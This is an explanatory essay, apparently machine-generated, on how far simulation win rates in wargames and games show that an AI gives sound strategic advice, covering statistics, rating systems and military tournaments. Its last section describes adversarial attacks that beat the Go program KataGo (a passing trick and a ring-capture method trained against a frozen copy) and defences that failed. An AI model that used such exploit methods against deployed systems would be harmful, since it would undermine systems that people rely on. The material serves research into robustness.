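# How much simulation win rates reveal about the quality of AI strategic advice

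## What is a simulation win rate, and what is good strategic advice?

A simulation win rate is the share of simulated contests that a system wins, under a stated victory condition and against stated opponents. AI researchers have used win rates for decades to compare programs that play chess, Go or poker. Armed forces now run AI systems in wargames too, and some people take a high score there as a reason to trust such systems' advice on war, crises and business. A win rate measures how often the system won when it made the moves itself inside a model that somebody built, whereas a person who receives advice decides whether to act on it in the real world.

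The US Marine Corps is running a tournament that will produce figures of this kind. "Mindgame" runs from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. Service members, government civilians and defence contractors play online against an AI-controlled adversary, in scenarios with drone swarms and carrier strike groups, using the commercial wargame software Command Professional Edition. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) quotes the Marine Corps as saying that the AI "is not a scripted computer opponent" and adjusts its strategy as the game unfolds. The AI comes from Strategy Robot, which the Carnegie Mellon professor Tuomas Sandholm founded to apply the methods of his poker program Libratus to military simulation. According to Mönch's *Poker Robot Implementing Defense Innovation Unit Programme*, a Pentagon office gave the company a $10 million contract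 for that work. No results had appeared by 5 December.

If the AI wins nine in ten of its matches, that will be good evidence that it can beat the kind of people who apply to play in a military wargaming tournament, in scenarios the organisers chose, with ships and missiles behaving as they do in Command. This may be nearly enough for the Marine Corps's stated purpose. The announcement describes the agent as "a highly trained adversary", and an adversary used for training is useful mainly because it is hard to beat.

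Nobody could tell from the same nine-in-ten win rate how the agent would fare against a player who had spent six months looking for its habits, whether its moves would work at sea, or whether it could explain them to an admiral. Mindgame uses a separate tool for explanation, an after-action review program built on a large language model, which players can question about their strengths and weaknesses. Even if the Strategy Robot agent won every match, its win rate would not measure whether the review program gives sound advice.

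Interest extends beyond the Marines. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that a top Air Force official said on 30 November that the growth of AI would transform military wargames. The Air Force has already run experiments in which AI tools drafted plans alongside human planners.

### The vocabulary

A *wargame* is a model of conflict in which players make some or all of the key decisions. A very large recent example is Global 21, which the US Naval War College ran for the commander of the Pacific Fleet. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk) describes more than 700 participants playing through nine 20-hour days. Players were traditionally human, and some specialists still want them to be. *Might wargaming be another instance where “Anything you can do, AI can do better”?* (Ellison and Shepherd,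 2025) includes human players in its definition because it treats learning how people decide as the purpose of a wargame. Under that definition, a game between two AI systems would not be a wargame. Common usage now allows AI players.

A *simulator* is a computer model that plays out the results of decisions over time. In a naval simulator, a player orders a frigate to fire, and the software calculates the missile's flight, the attempt to intercept it and the damage. A wargame can use a map and an umpire instead of a simulator, and a simulator can run with no players present.

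*Adjudication* is the process of deciding what a player's action achieves, whether by rules, computer or umpire. If Red fires six missiles and an umpire rules that two get through, the umpire has adjudicated the attack. In a traditional two-sided game, a human "White cell" adjudicates. INFORMS (2019), the operations research society, describes it as a referee between a Blue team and a Red team. At Global 21, computer models did much of the adjudication.

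A *victory condition* is the rule that determines who has won, such as "Red wins if the carrier is out of action within 48 hours". A *course of action* is a military plan that states which forces do what, when and where. For example, two submarines close the strait before dawn on the first day while the carrier waits 600 miles to the east.

A *win rate* can depend on how draws are counted, as a recent match shows. An AI called Ataraxos, from researchers at four American universities, played the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer at Stratego, a board game in which each side hides the identity of its pieces. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) gives the score as 15 wins to one, with four draws. Ataraxos won 75% of all the games, but its win rate is 85% if each draw counts as half a win and 94% if draws are left out. The program is very strong by any of these counts.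 It was trained through *self-play*, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself, in this case over 163 million games.

A win rate also depends on which side the system plays. If a scenario favours Blue, a system that always plays Blue will win some games because of the scenario rather than its strategy. Another Marine Corps competition corrects for this in its qualifying rounds, described in Marine Corps University's *Road to the Commandant's Cup*, by having opponents play two games at once so that each plays both sides.

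### Playing and advising

A player only has to choose the next move, without explaining it, and can choose again from the new position if the move goes badly. An adviser gives a plan to someone else, who may carry it out late or only in part.

Good strategic advice is a recommendation that improves the decisions of the person who receives it, given that person's aims and limits, and that includes enough of its reasoning for them to notice when it no longer applies. Suppose a system recommends moving a carrier forward at dawn. The commander needs to know why, because if the reason is that enemy submarines are in port, the advice no longer applies once they sail. She needs to know how likely the recommendation is to be right. She also needs to know the second-best option and what she would give up by choosing it, since she may have aims the system was never given, such as keeping an ally's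 airfields out of the war or holding ships back for another theatre. Without this information, the recommendation may be close to useless to her, even if the system would win the game by acting on it.

Ellison and Shepherd add that players can make identical decisions with quite different ideas of what is going on, so the decisions are only a loose guide to the thinking behind them. An adviser should also explain its advice, and a record of moves, even winning ones, doesn't provide that explanation.

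Chess offers the clearest evidence that a system can play well without giving people useful advice, because chess engines have been stronger than any human for years. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for human players. An engine evaluates a position on the assumption that a precise series of best moves will follow, and most people cannot find those moves. A player who follows the advice for two moves and then doesn't know how to continue may end up worse off than with a less ambitious plan she understood.

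*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) measures the difference using collaborative chess variants in which a strong program shares the play with a much weaker partner. Conventional engines, which are built to find near-optimal moves, were inadequate partners. Programs designed to allow for the partner's mistakes did better than a leading engine based on AlphaZero, although they were weaker at ordinary chess. This suggests that ranking advisers by playing strength can mislead, though the weak partners were also chess engines, and sharing a game is different from advising a general.

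Playing strength still matters. Grandmasters benefit from preparing with chess engines that give no reasons, because they are good enough to work the reasons out. They can also set up the position and test a reply as often as they like. A defence minister in a crisis lacks the skill to work out the reasons behind unexplained advice and can't test it repeatedly.

Plans can be tested separately from the players who wrote them. Fight Club International, a wargaming community, has run an exercise with the game *Flashpoint Campaigns: Cold War* in which every team plans the same brigade operation, writes its plan up as a short order, and gives it to another team. Each team then fights the AI using the plan it received. A team therefore can't make up for its own bad plan by playing well, and a clever plan does badly if other teams can't follow it. Most published win rates come from contests in which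 teams don't exchange plans.

### Good decisions and good results

*Decision quality* is how good a choice was given what the chooser could know at the time, as distinct from how it turned out. A simple gamble separates the two:

- Option 1: $200 for certain.
- Option 2: an 80% chance of $300, and a 20% chance of nothing.

Option 2 is worth $240 on average (0.8 × $300). It is the better choice for someone who can afford the risk, even when it turns out to pay nothing, which happens one time in five.

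People find this hard to keep in mind. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, described this gamble and several others to 40 people, and told them that a fair roulette wheel settled the result and that the man choosing knew nothing relevant that they did not. The participants then rated the quality of his thinking on a scale from −30 to 30. The average rating was 7.5 when he took the gamble and won, and −6.5 when he took it and lost. Ratings of the safe choice also depended on the wheel. Taking the $200 was rated 15.1 on average if he would have lost the gamble, and 9.3 if he would have won.

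In their first experiment, only 20 students rated medical decisions. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated his decision 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

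Twenty students is a small sample, but the finding has been replicated. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online, with hypotheses registered in advance. The gap between ratings after success and after failure was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. Some of the increase probably comes from the design, because each person in the new study saw only one version of the case, whereas the original students saw them all and often repeated an earlier rating from memory.

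Like these participants, an audience that has just watched an AI win a wargame will probably think better of its plan than the plan deserves. Ellison and Shepherd point out that when dice or random draws settle part of the result, it may be impossible to tell from the outcome whether a decision was the best available.

A defender of win rates can fairly reply that one win may be luck, but luck averages out over a thousand games. Baron and Hershey would agree up to a point, since they accept outcomes as evidence across a run of similar decisions. In their example, each card drawn from a deck with an unknown share of red cards gives some information about the deck. Outcome bias is therefore a strong reason to distrust a single spectacular victory, but a much weaker reason to distrust a long record.

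A long record has limits too. A thousand draws from one deck don't show what would happen with another deck. A win rate also leaves out how much a player gives up to win and how much a player loses in defeat. If the chance of getting the $300 fell from 80% to 60%, and winning meant finishing with more money than the player who took the $200, the gambler would win 60% of the contests but earn only $180 on average, while the other player would earn $200.

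### From a score to advice

The argument from a win rate to trustworthy advice runs through four claims:

1. The system's score reflects good play in this game.
2. The system is skilled against any opponent, including those it has not met.
3. It would perform well at the real task.
4. Its advice would help the people who receive it.

Any one of these can be false while the others are true. For example, a lopsided scenario or a generous way of counting draws can inflate a competent system's score and make it seem better than it is.

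A win rate also depends on the opponents. A program that always plays rock will win 100% of its games against people who always play scissors, but it will lose every game to someone who notices the pattern and plays paper. This weakness is called *exploitability*, which is how much the best possible opponent could gain against a fixed strategy. An ordinary win rate does not measure it because the best possible opponent is rarely among those tested.

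A system might be unbeatable in the simulator and still fail outside it. Suppose the software makes one kind of missile hit twice as often as it really does. The strongest player in that simulator will be the one who relies most on the missile, and a fleet that copied the strategy would discover the error only in combat. Engineers call the difference between performance in a simulator and performance in the real task the *sim-to-real gap*. The main defence against it is *validation*, checking whether a model represents the real world well enough for a stated use. Many wargamers would say that their games do not predict real wars and were never meant to. If so, a score in one gives little support to the third claim.

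Finally, a system could be superb at command but still advise poorly, because its plan might depend on speed that a human staff cannot match, or on a second phase that the president will forbid.

If each of the four claims has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The real probabilities are unknown and will vary from case to case, but the combined probability can never be higher than the lowest of them. Direct evidence on the fourth claim, from trials in which people act on the advice, would make it largely unnecessary to establish the first three.

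The Pentagon is about to make a similar inference about people. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a Joint Warfighter Evaluation for colonels and Navy captains seeking promotion (Oliverio, *Pentagon adds new ‘warfighter’ evaluation for officers seeking first star*, 2026). Each service will choose its own format, and digital wargames are among the options (Davis, *Pentagon Adds Battlefield Test to General Officer Promotions*, 2026, a short note that draws on *The Hill*). A promotion board can weigh a colonel's good score alongside two decades of postings and reports, but a new AI system usually has no such record, so evaluators have to rely much more on its score.

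## What does a win rate measure inside the game?

A published win rate estimates the chance that the system would win another contest of the same kind. Luck can make this estimate inaccurate, and so can reporting the best of many results. The estimate may not hold for other kinds of contest, because changing the opponent or the side the system plays can turn a system that always wins into one that always loses.

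### How much of a record is luck

In a well-known simulated dogfight, an AI beat a human pilot five games to none. A system that wins only 60% of its games in the long run will still win five in a row about 8% of the time (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08), so a perfect record over five games doesn't rule out a fairly modest long-run win rate.

A confidence interval gives the range of true win rates that fit a record reasonably well. People usually use a method whose intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time. The textbook formula is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the share of games won and n is the number of games. The formula fails for a 5–0 record because 1 − p̂ is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100% and wrongly implies that five games leave no uncertainty.

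The textbook interval can also be unreliable when the record isn't perfect. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated how often it contains the true rate. When the true rate is 50%, it does so 95.1% of the time after 17 trials but only 91.9% after 40. For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend either the Wilson interval or a similar one.

The Wilson interval keeps every possible true win rate p that lies close enough to the observed share, where "close enough" means |p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Squaring both sides and solving for p gives the two limits:

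(p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

For the 5–0 record, p̂ is 1 and n is 5. The first part of the numerator is 1 + 3.84/10 = 1.384, the part after the ± sign is 1.96 × √(3.84/100) = 0.384, and the denominator is 1 + 3.84/5 = 1.768. The lower limit is 1.000/1.768, or about 57%, and the upper limit is 100%.

| Record | Share won | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
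| 5–0 | 100% | 100% to 100% | 57% to 100% |
| 32–18 | 64% | 51% to 77% | 50% to 76% |
| 189–67 | 74% | 68% to 79% | 68% to 79% |

The two longer records come from Generals.io, an online game in which players raise armies on a grid, see only the area around their own territory, and try to capture the enemy's base. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for seven days on four graphics processors. They entered one fixed version of it on the game's public ladder for two-player matches from 8 April to 8 June 2026, using two accounts to collect games twice as fast. The site's matchmaker chose the opponents, and the researchers arranged no rated games in advance. Excluding games between the two accounts, the agent played 1,147 rated games against 173 accounts and won 82.5% of them. It also finished first in all ten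 weekly standings that overlapped the trial.

The agent beat the two strongest humans, Mithraaaa and shimatetsu, 189–67 and 32–18. Those totals include 15 games played after the two-month window, up to 20 September. The later games barely affect the record against Mithraaaa, but they matter for shimatetsu. Within the window, the agent led shimatetsu 25–17, and the Wilson interval for its win rate was about 45% to 73%, which includes an even match. The agent then won seven of their next eight games, which moved the lower limit just past 50%. The researchers list every later game and use the same closing date for both players, so there is no sign that they stopped at a convenient moment. Even so, the evidence that the agent is better than shimatetsu is thin, while its record against Mithraaaa is very strong evidence that it is the better player.

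The formula also assumes that every game is a separate trial with the same chance of winning. Real games rarely meet this assumption, because an opponent may be tired for a whole evening or may learn from one match to the next. Straka and colleagues treat their ten weekly standings as one long record rather than ten separate tests, and they estimate the uncertainty in their Elo ratings by resampling whole days of games instead of single games. The problem is worse between two computer players. If neither player uses randomness and the scenario always starts the same way, a thousand games will all be identical, and an interval calculated from n = 1,000 is meaningless.

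Halving the width of the interval around a win rate takes about four times as many games. More games also can't separate the different skills that go into winning. Generals.io allows a move every half-second, and the agent never gets tired or distracted, so some of its lead over humans may come from speed and steadiness, which would be of little use in giving strategic advice.

### Which opponents, and which side

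The agent's 82.5% win rate is an average over the opponents who happened to be on the ladder. It won 88% of its games against humans the site rated below 80, and 70% against those rated 100 or higher. On a ladder with more experts, the same agent would have had a lower overall win rate.

For *Legal Is Not Good*, Lucca (2026) wrote a small strategy game called hexfolk in November 2026, so that no AI model could have been trained on it. Two players expand across an island of hexagons, and a player wins by capturing the enemy capital or by having the higher score after 30 rounds. Lucca preregistered the study, recording his questions and the answers he expected before the games. He tuned his players on one set of islands and tested them on another. For the models that cost money to run, each pair played 50 games, one from each seat on 25 test islands. He ranked one player above another only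 when their Wilson confidence intervals did not overlap.

One of the agents, gemini-decision, is a Google model that chooses from a list of options instead of writing text. Its results depended almost entirely on the opponent:

| Opponent | Games won by gemini-decision | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Picks legal moves at random | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| Tries each move and keeps the one that looks best | 22% | 13% to 35% |
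| Follows a short list of priorities | 0% | 0% to 7% |

The last opponent is a program a few lines long. It makes the first available move from a ranked list, which starts with capturing a city and then making a winning attack. It beat the Google model in all 50 of their games. The model won 34% of its 150 games overall, so a company selling it could truthfully advertise a win rate of 80% or 34%, while a competitor could just as truthfully say that the model never beat a simple script.

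Lucca's results show that a win over random play means little. The two small open language models he tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, lost most of their games even to the random player when he restricted them to legal moves, contrary to his prediction. He had a small budget and tested only cheap models on a single game, so his results don't show how the strongest models would do.

Fifty games were also too few to settle one of Lucca's comparisons. Another model, nimble-decision, won 40% of its games against the priority list and lost 54%. The intervals overlap, and Lucca leaves open whether the model or the list is better.

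Moving first hardly matters in hexfolk, where the hand-written player who did so won 51.5% of the games that had a winner. Military scenarios are rarely so balanced. *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent built on a language model from the Chinese company Zhipu in 16 scenarios on MiaoSuan, a Chinese wargaming platform. In each scenario, the agent played separate games against a scripted Red side and a scripted Blue side. In scenario 2030111194, it won none of its games against Red and all of its games against Blue. The results table lists its average as 50%, the same as for an agent that won half its games from each side.

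Most of the other scenarios were lopsided too. Across all 16, the agent averaged 19% against Red and 63% against Blue, and in six of them it never beat Red. It averaged 45% in two scenarios, but won 40% and 50% from the two sides in one and 10% and 80% in the other. Yin and colleagues don't state how many games each figure is based on, but all the figures are multiples of 10%, which would fit ten games. With ten games, the Wilson interval is 0% to 28% for no wins and 72% to 100% for ten wins, so luck is unlikely to explain a gap between 0% and 100%.

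Several other explanations are more likely. The scenario may favour Red, the Red script may be better than the Blue script, or the agent may be bad at commanding Blue. If the Red script always beats the Blue script, the scripts would also score 0% as Blue and 100% as Red in the agent's place, so the result reveals almost nothing about the agent. A match between the two scripts would be easy to run and would help settle this.

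Playing both sides, as in the Marine Corps competition described earlier, is a fair way to rank players. It is less useful for judging an adviser, because a commander fights on only one side and needs the win rate for that side.

### Ratings and cycles

Players of chess and online games usually deal with unequal opponents by using ratings. In the Elo system, each player i has a single number rᵢ, and the predicted probability that i beats j is

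1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

In the Elo rating system, a player with a 200-point lead is expected to win 76% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead 91%. After each game, the winner gains K × (1 − p) points and the loser loses the same number, where K is a constant and p is the winner's predicted chance of winning. A player gains very little by beating a much weaker opponent and so can't climb far by beating beginners, which makes the rating more useful than a raw win rate.

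The constant K sets how quickly Elo ratings change, and it can affect how certain the conclusions are. Straka and colleagues recalculated ratings from all 173,776 ranked games on the ladder during their trial. Their agent came first whether K was 10, 20 or 40, with a lead of between 137 and 156 points. But their estimate of the chance that some other player was rated at least as high rose from 0.3% at K = 10 to 25% at K = 40. A large K makes a rating depend on a player's last few games, so a player on a winning streak can look like the best on the ladder.

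Elo ranks players by a single number, but some groups of players have no consistent ranking. Suppose system A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If they all play each other equally often, each wins half its games and all three get the same rating. Elo then predicts that each side has a 50% chance of winning any match, when the actual chances are 70% and 30%.

If A beats B in 70% of games and C in 30%, its overall win rate depends on the mix of opponents. In a pool that is 80% B and 20% C, A wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of its games. In a pool that is 80% C and 20% B, the same A wins 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 38%. Playing a million games would estimate either figure very precisely, but neither would be A's "true" strength, because A has no strength independent of the pool.

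Cycles like this occur between real programs. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) looked at results among seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a rival Go program, Zen. Three of these eight programs formed a cycle. Of the versions in the table, AlphaGo-value relied on a neural network trained to judge positions, and AlphaGo-policy relied on one trained to suggest moves.

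| Match | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo-value against AlphaGo-policy | 70% | 41% |
| AlphaGo-policy against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against AlphaGo-value | 60% | 42% |

Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. Balduzzi and colleagues then added two numbers to each player's rating to describe its style, and the new ratings predicted the right favourite in all three, giving it a 72%, 98% and 55% chance of winning.

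They also point out that anyone can inflate a player's rating by adding copies of an opponent it beats. This can happen by accident. A laboratory that tests its new agent against twenty earlier versions of one program, for example, has in effect tested it against one opponent twenty times. Their remedy, Nash averaging, weights each opponent by how often a sensible person would pick it in an imaginary second game, where two people each pick a player from the table and the two picks play each other. In the cycle above, A, B and C would each get a third of the weight. If somebody added fifty copies of B, the copies would share B's third, and A would still score 50%. However, the method can only reweight opponents in the table, so it gives no weight to a style that nobody tested.

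*On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that cycles are not the main problem with Elo ratings. It says that real games are mostly transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C then A beats C, but that the sizes of the advantages don't add up as Elo requires. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, Elo implies that A beats C 84% of the time. If the real figure were 75%, Elo would still rank the players correctly but would predict the wrong win rate. Lucca's hand-written players fit the claim about transitivity, since all five stand in one clear order.

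Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, suggest why cycles may matter less among very strong players. They picture a game's strategies arranged from weakest at the bottom to strongest at the top, with the width at each level showing how many beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom because few strategies are bad enough to lose to everything. It is widest in the middle, where players of similar strength have many different styles, each with its own weaknesses. It narrows towards the top because fewer styles remain viable and the outcome depends mostly on skill.

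"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" includes a proof that the middle must be very wide in long games, meaning that it holds many strategies that beat one another in cycles. The proof uses players who identify themselves through a code in their opening moves, then win or lose on purpose according to a list agreed beforehand. The list can contain any cycle, and Go is long enough for one with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Nobody trying to win would play like this, since it wastes moves and sometimes means losing deliberately, so these cycles sit well below the top level of play.

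Czarnecki and colleagues tested by experiment whether the top is narrow, since the proof doesn't show this. They generated roughly 1,000 computer players of varying strength for each game, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, and compared them with one another. The spinning-top shape appeared in all the real games they examined. *JiangJun* (2023), a study of Chinese chess, found the same pattern in more than 10,000 games from an online platform, with the strongest cycles among mid-rated players.

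This is somewhat reassuring for anyone relying on results between top-level systems. It is less reassuring when a system has beaten only middling opponents, because the system may still be in the wide part of the spinning top. In the Generals.io data, the agent's win rate falls steadily as its opponents' ratings rise, much as it would if skill almost entirely determined the results. That is encouraging, but the data can't rule out a style of play that gives the agent particular trouble. One player with a peak rating of 100 lost to the agent only 12–9, and 21 games are too few to tell whether that player's style or good luck kept the score close.

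The pattern has exceptions. Even on a 3 × 3 Go board, the strongest players in the experiment needed some variety of style. The pattern fails completely in Blotto, where each player divides a force among several battlefields without seeing how the other has divided theirs, and the larger force takes each battlefield. The better the players are, the more plans they need to mix. Czarnecki and colleagues regard Blotto as a game for theorists rather than one that people play for fun, but it is also the most military game in their study. A wargame with hidden deployments may resemble Go or Blotto, and until somebody measures which, a single rating for a wargaming system deserves some suspicion.

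### Picking the best of many

So far we have assumed that a system is chosen first and scored afterwards. Planners often instead simulate many courses of action and recommend the one with the highest win rate. Selecting by win rate introduces a bias of its own, even if the simulator is perfect and the simulated opponent is exactly the right one.

Suppose a staff has 100 plans, each of which would truly win half the time, and simulates each plan 100 times. Chance alone will spread the results around 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points. The highest of 100 such results is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above 50%, so the best-looking plan will show a win rate of about 62% even though it is no better than the other 99.

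*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. Each of the 100 estimates is unbiased, meaning right on average, and the bias comes entirely from choosing the highest. A short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) compares the chosen plan with the plan that is truly best. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as the best plan's, because the staff chose the highest estimate, and its true value is no higher. Its error, the estimate minus the true value, is therefore at least as large as the best plan's. The best plan's error averages zero, so the chosen plan's error averages zero or more.

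The exaggeration grows with the number of candidates. When all of them are equally good, it averages 0.85 standard deviations for three and 1.54 for ten, according to Smith and Winkler. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a figure of about two for 30. The exaggeration shrinks when one option is better than the rest, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler's original paper indicated, because the simulation contained an error that they corrected in 2007. If three plans truly win 45%, 50% and 55% of the time and each is run 100 times, the corrected figures imply that the plan with the highest simulated win rate will be the best one 73% of the time, and that its simulated win rate will exceed its true one by 2.7 points on average. The uncorrected figure would have been 1.1 points.

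An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for choosing a plan because it won the most runs. The Wilson interval for 62 wins in 100 runs is 52% to 71%, which suggests that the plan is better than even. But the 95% guarantee applies only to a plan the analyst chose before seeing the results. Among 100 plans with a true win rate of 50%, a few will have intervals entirely above 50% by luck.

The simplest correction is to run the winning plan in another hundred simulations. Because these played no part in the choice, they give an unbiased estimate of the win rate, which in this example will probably be near 50%. Lucca's use of separate islands for tuning and testing follows the same logic. More runs at the start also help. With 10,000 runs of each plan instead of 100, the best of the 100 equal plans would show a win rate of only about 51%.

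Analysts can also correct for the number of plans by requiring stronger evidence when there are more of them. To keep the overall error rate at 5% across 100 plans, they can allow each plan an error rate of 0.05%, which raises z in the Wilson formula from 1.96 to about 3.48. The interval for 62 wins in 100 then runs from 45% to 77% and no longer excludes a 50% win rate.

Smith and Winkler themselves recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate towards what one would expect of a typical plan. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, recalls a separate paper from a year later that arrived at much the same method. In its basic form:

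adjusted win rate = m + w(v − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Here v is the plan's observed win rate, m is the average over all plans, τ is how much the plans' true win rates vary, and σ is how much variation luck adds. The analyst can estimate τ from the results. If the 100 observed win rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, luck explains all of it, so τ is about zero and every plan's estimate is adjusted to 50%. If the standard deviation is 7 points, luck explains about half of the variance (25 out of 49), so w is about one half. The top plan's observed win rate would then be about 68%, and the adjustment would lower it to about 59%.

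The adjustment changes the win rates, but it can reorder the plans, and so change the recommendation, only if some plans have had more runs than others. Suppose that m is 50% and τ is 5 points, and that one plan won 8 of its 10 runs while another won 650 of 1,000. The first plan has the higher raw win rate, 80% against 65%, but the adjustment lowers it to about 53% and the second to about 64%.

The same bias appears whenever someone selects the best results. A developer may try dozens of versions of an agent and publish only the best one's win rate, or report only the three scenarios out of twenty in which it did well. To correct for this, a reader needs to know how many candidates there were and how many runs each had.

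Fresh runs also don't correct mistakes in the simulator. An error like the overrated missile described earlier recurs in every new run, and the more plans a staff searches through, the more likely the winning plan is to depend on that error.

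## Does a high win rate survive an opponent who studies the system?

Some high win rates fall sharply once an opponent studies the system. Go programs far stronger than any human have lost almost every game to an attacker trained to exploit one weakness, even though amateurs can beat that attacker. But a Stratego AI kept winning against a champion who had three weeks to look for its weaknesses.

### Best responses

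The *best response* to a strategy is the counter-strategy that scores highest against it on average. Suppose everyone at a rock-paper-scissors tournament plays rock half the time and splits the rest evenly between paper and scissors. A program that always plays paper will win 50% of its rounds, lose 25% and draw 25%. With 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, it averages 0.25 points a round, the most any strategy could average against these players. But the best response to the program is to play scissors every time, so an opponent who knows it always plays paper can win every round.

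Exploitability puts a number on this weakness:

exploitability of s = (max over t of u(t, s)) − v

Here u(t, s) is the average score of an opponent who plays strategy t against s, and v is the score that opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors v is 0, so the always-paper program has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible. Subtracting v matters when a scenario is lopsided. If Blue would lose 70% of its games even with perfect play, a system that loses 70% of its games as Blue may have no weakness.

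A program that picks rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability has an exploitability of 0, because no opponent can do better than break even against it. It would also only break even in the tournament, so the most exploitable strategy, always playing paper, would finish above the least exploitable one. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns of the same problem in more complex games, where tests against fixed opponents can favour brittle agents that exploit those opponents' particular mistakes.

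Computers can calculate exploitability exactly if a game is small enough. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does so for games that fit in a computer's memory, but uses head-to-head matches for larger ones. For a game as large as Go, researchers can train an opponent to beat the system and measure how much that opponent wins. The system's exploitability is at least that high, because the best possible opponent would do at least as well.

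*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies this test to Solly, an AI that plays Liar's Poker. In a small three-player version of the game, trained opponents won about 1 unit a round from an early version of Solly, but only about 0.25 from later ones. The later versions were harder to exploit, although a better-trained opponent might win more than 0.25 from them.

### The attacks on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to beat KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it searches ahead before each move. Programmers measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions KataGo considers.

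The researchers replaced self-play with what they call victim-play. Their program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a self-play program uses its own network to predict its opponent's moves. It began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started winning. It could get the network's output for any position, but it couldn't see the network's internal settings.

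The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Developing it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the attack lost all 1,000 games that followed.

The researchers trained a second attack against the repaired program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. The attack gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the threat only one move before the capture. An AI adviser with this flaw would report high confidence in a strategy until just before it failed.

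The ring attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. More search lowered the attack's win rate, but at ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attack still won 72% of 50 games (Wilson interval 58% to 83%).

The attacking program plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. This cycle includes one of the strongest players in the world, although Czarnecki and colleagues had given some reason to expect such cycles to be rarer among very strong players. Testing KataGo against ordinary opponents, however skilled, would probably miss the weakness, because nobody would play this way except to exploit it.

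Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the attack by studying the program's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

Keeping a military system secret, so that no enemy has a copy to practise on, would make an attack harder to find but may not prevent one. Other players have used the ring attack to beat several programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public. An enemy might therefore find a weakness in a similar system and try it on the secret one.

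Ordinary use also exposes weaknesses less reliably than a deliberate attack does. Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing and studying with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before they did.

### Attempts at a repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attack had lost all 50 games against a new version using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their program further against the improved KataGo, and the retrained program won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

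Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly:

- **Training on known attacks.** They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had practised on many more ring positions.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** They trained KataGo against an attacker, trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and continued for nine rounds.
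- **A different kind of network.** They built a new Go program around a vision transformer, in case KataGo's type of neural network was causing the weakness.

All three defences failed against newly trained attackers, as these results show:

| Defence | New attack | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, December 2023 version | Stones offered as a "gift" | 512 | 91% |
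| Known attacks, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known attacks, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
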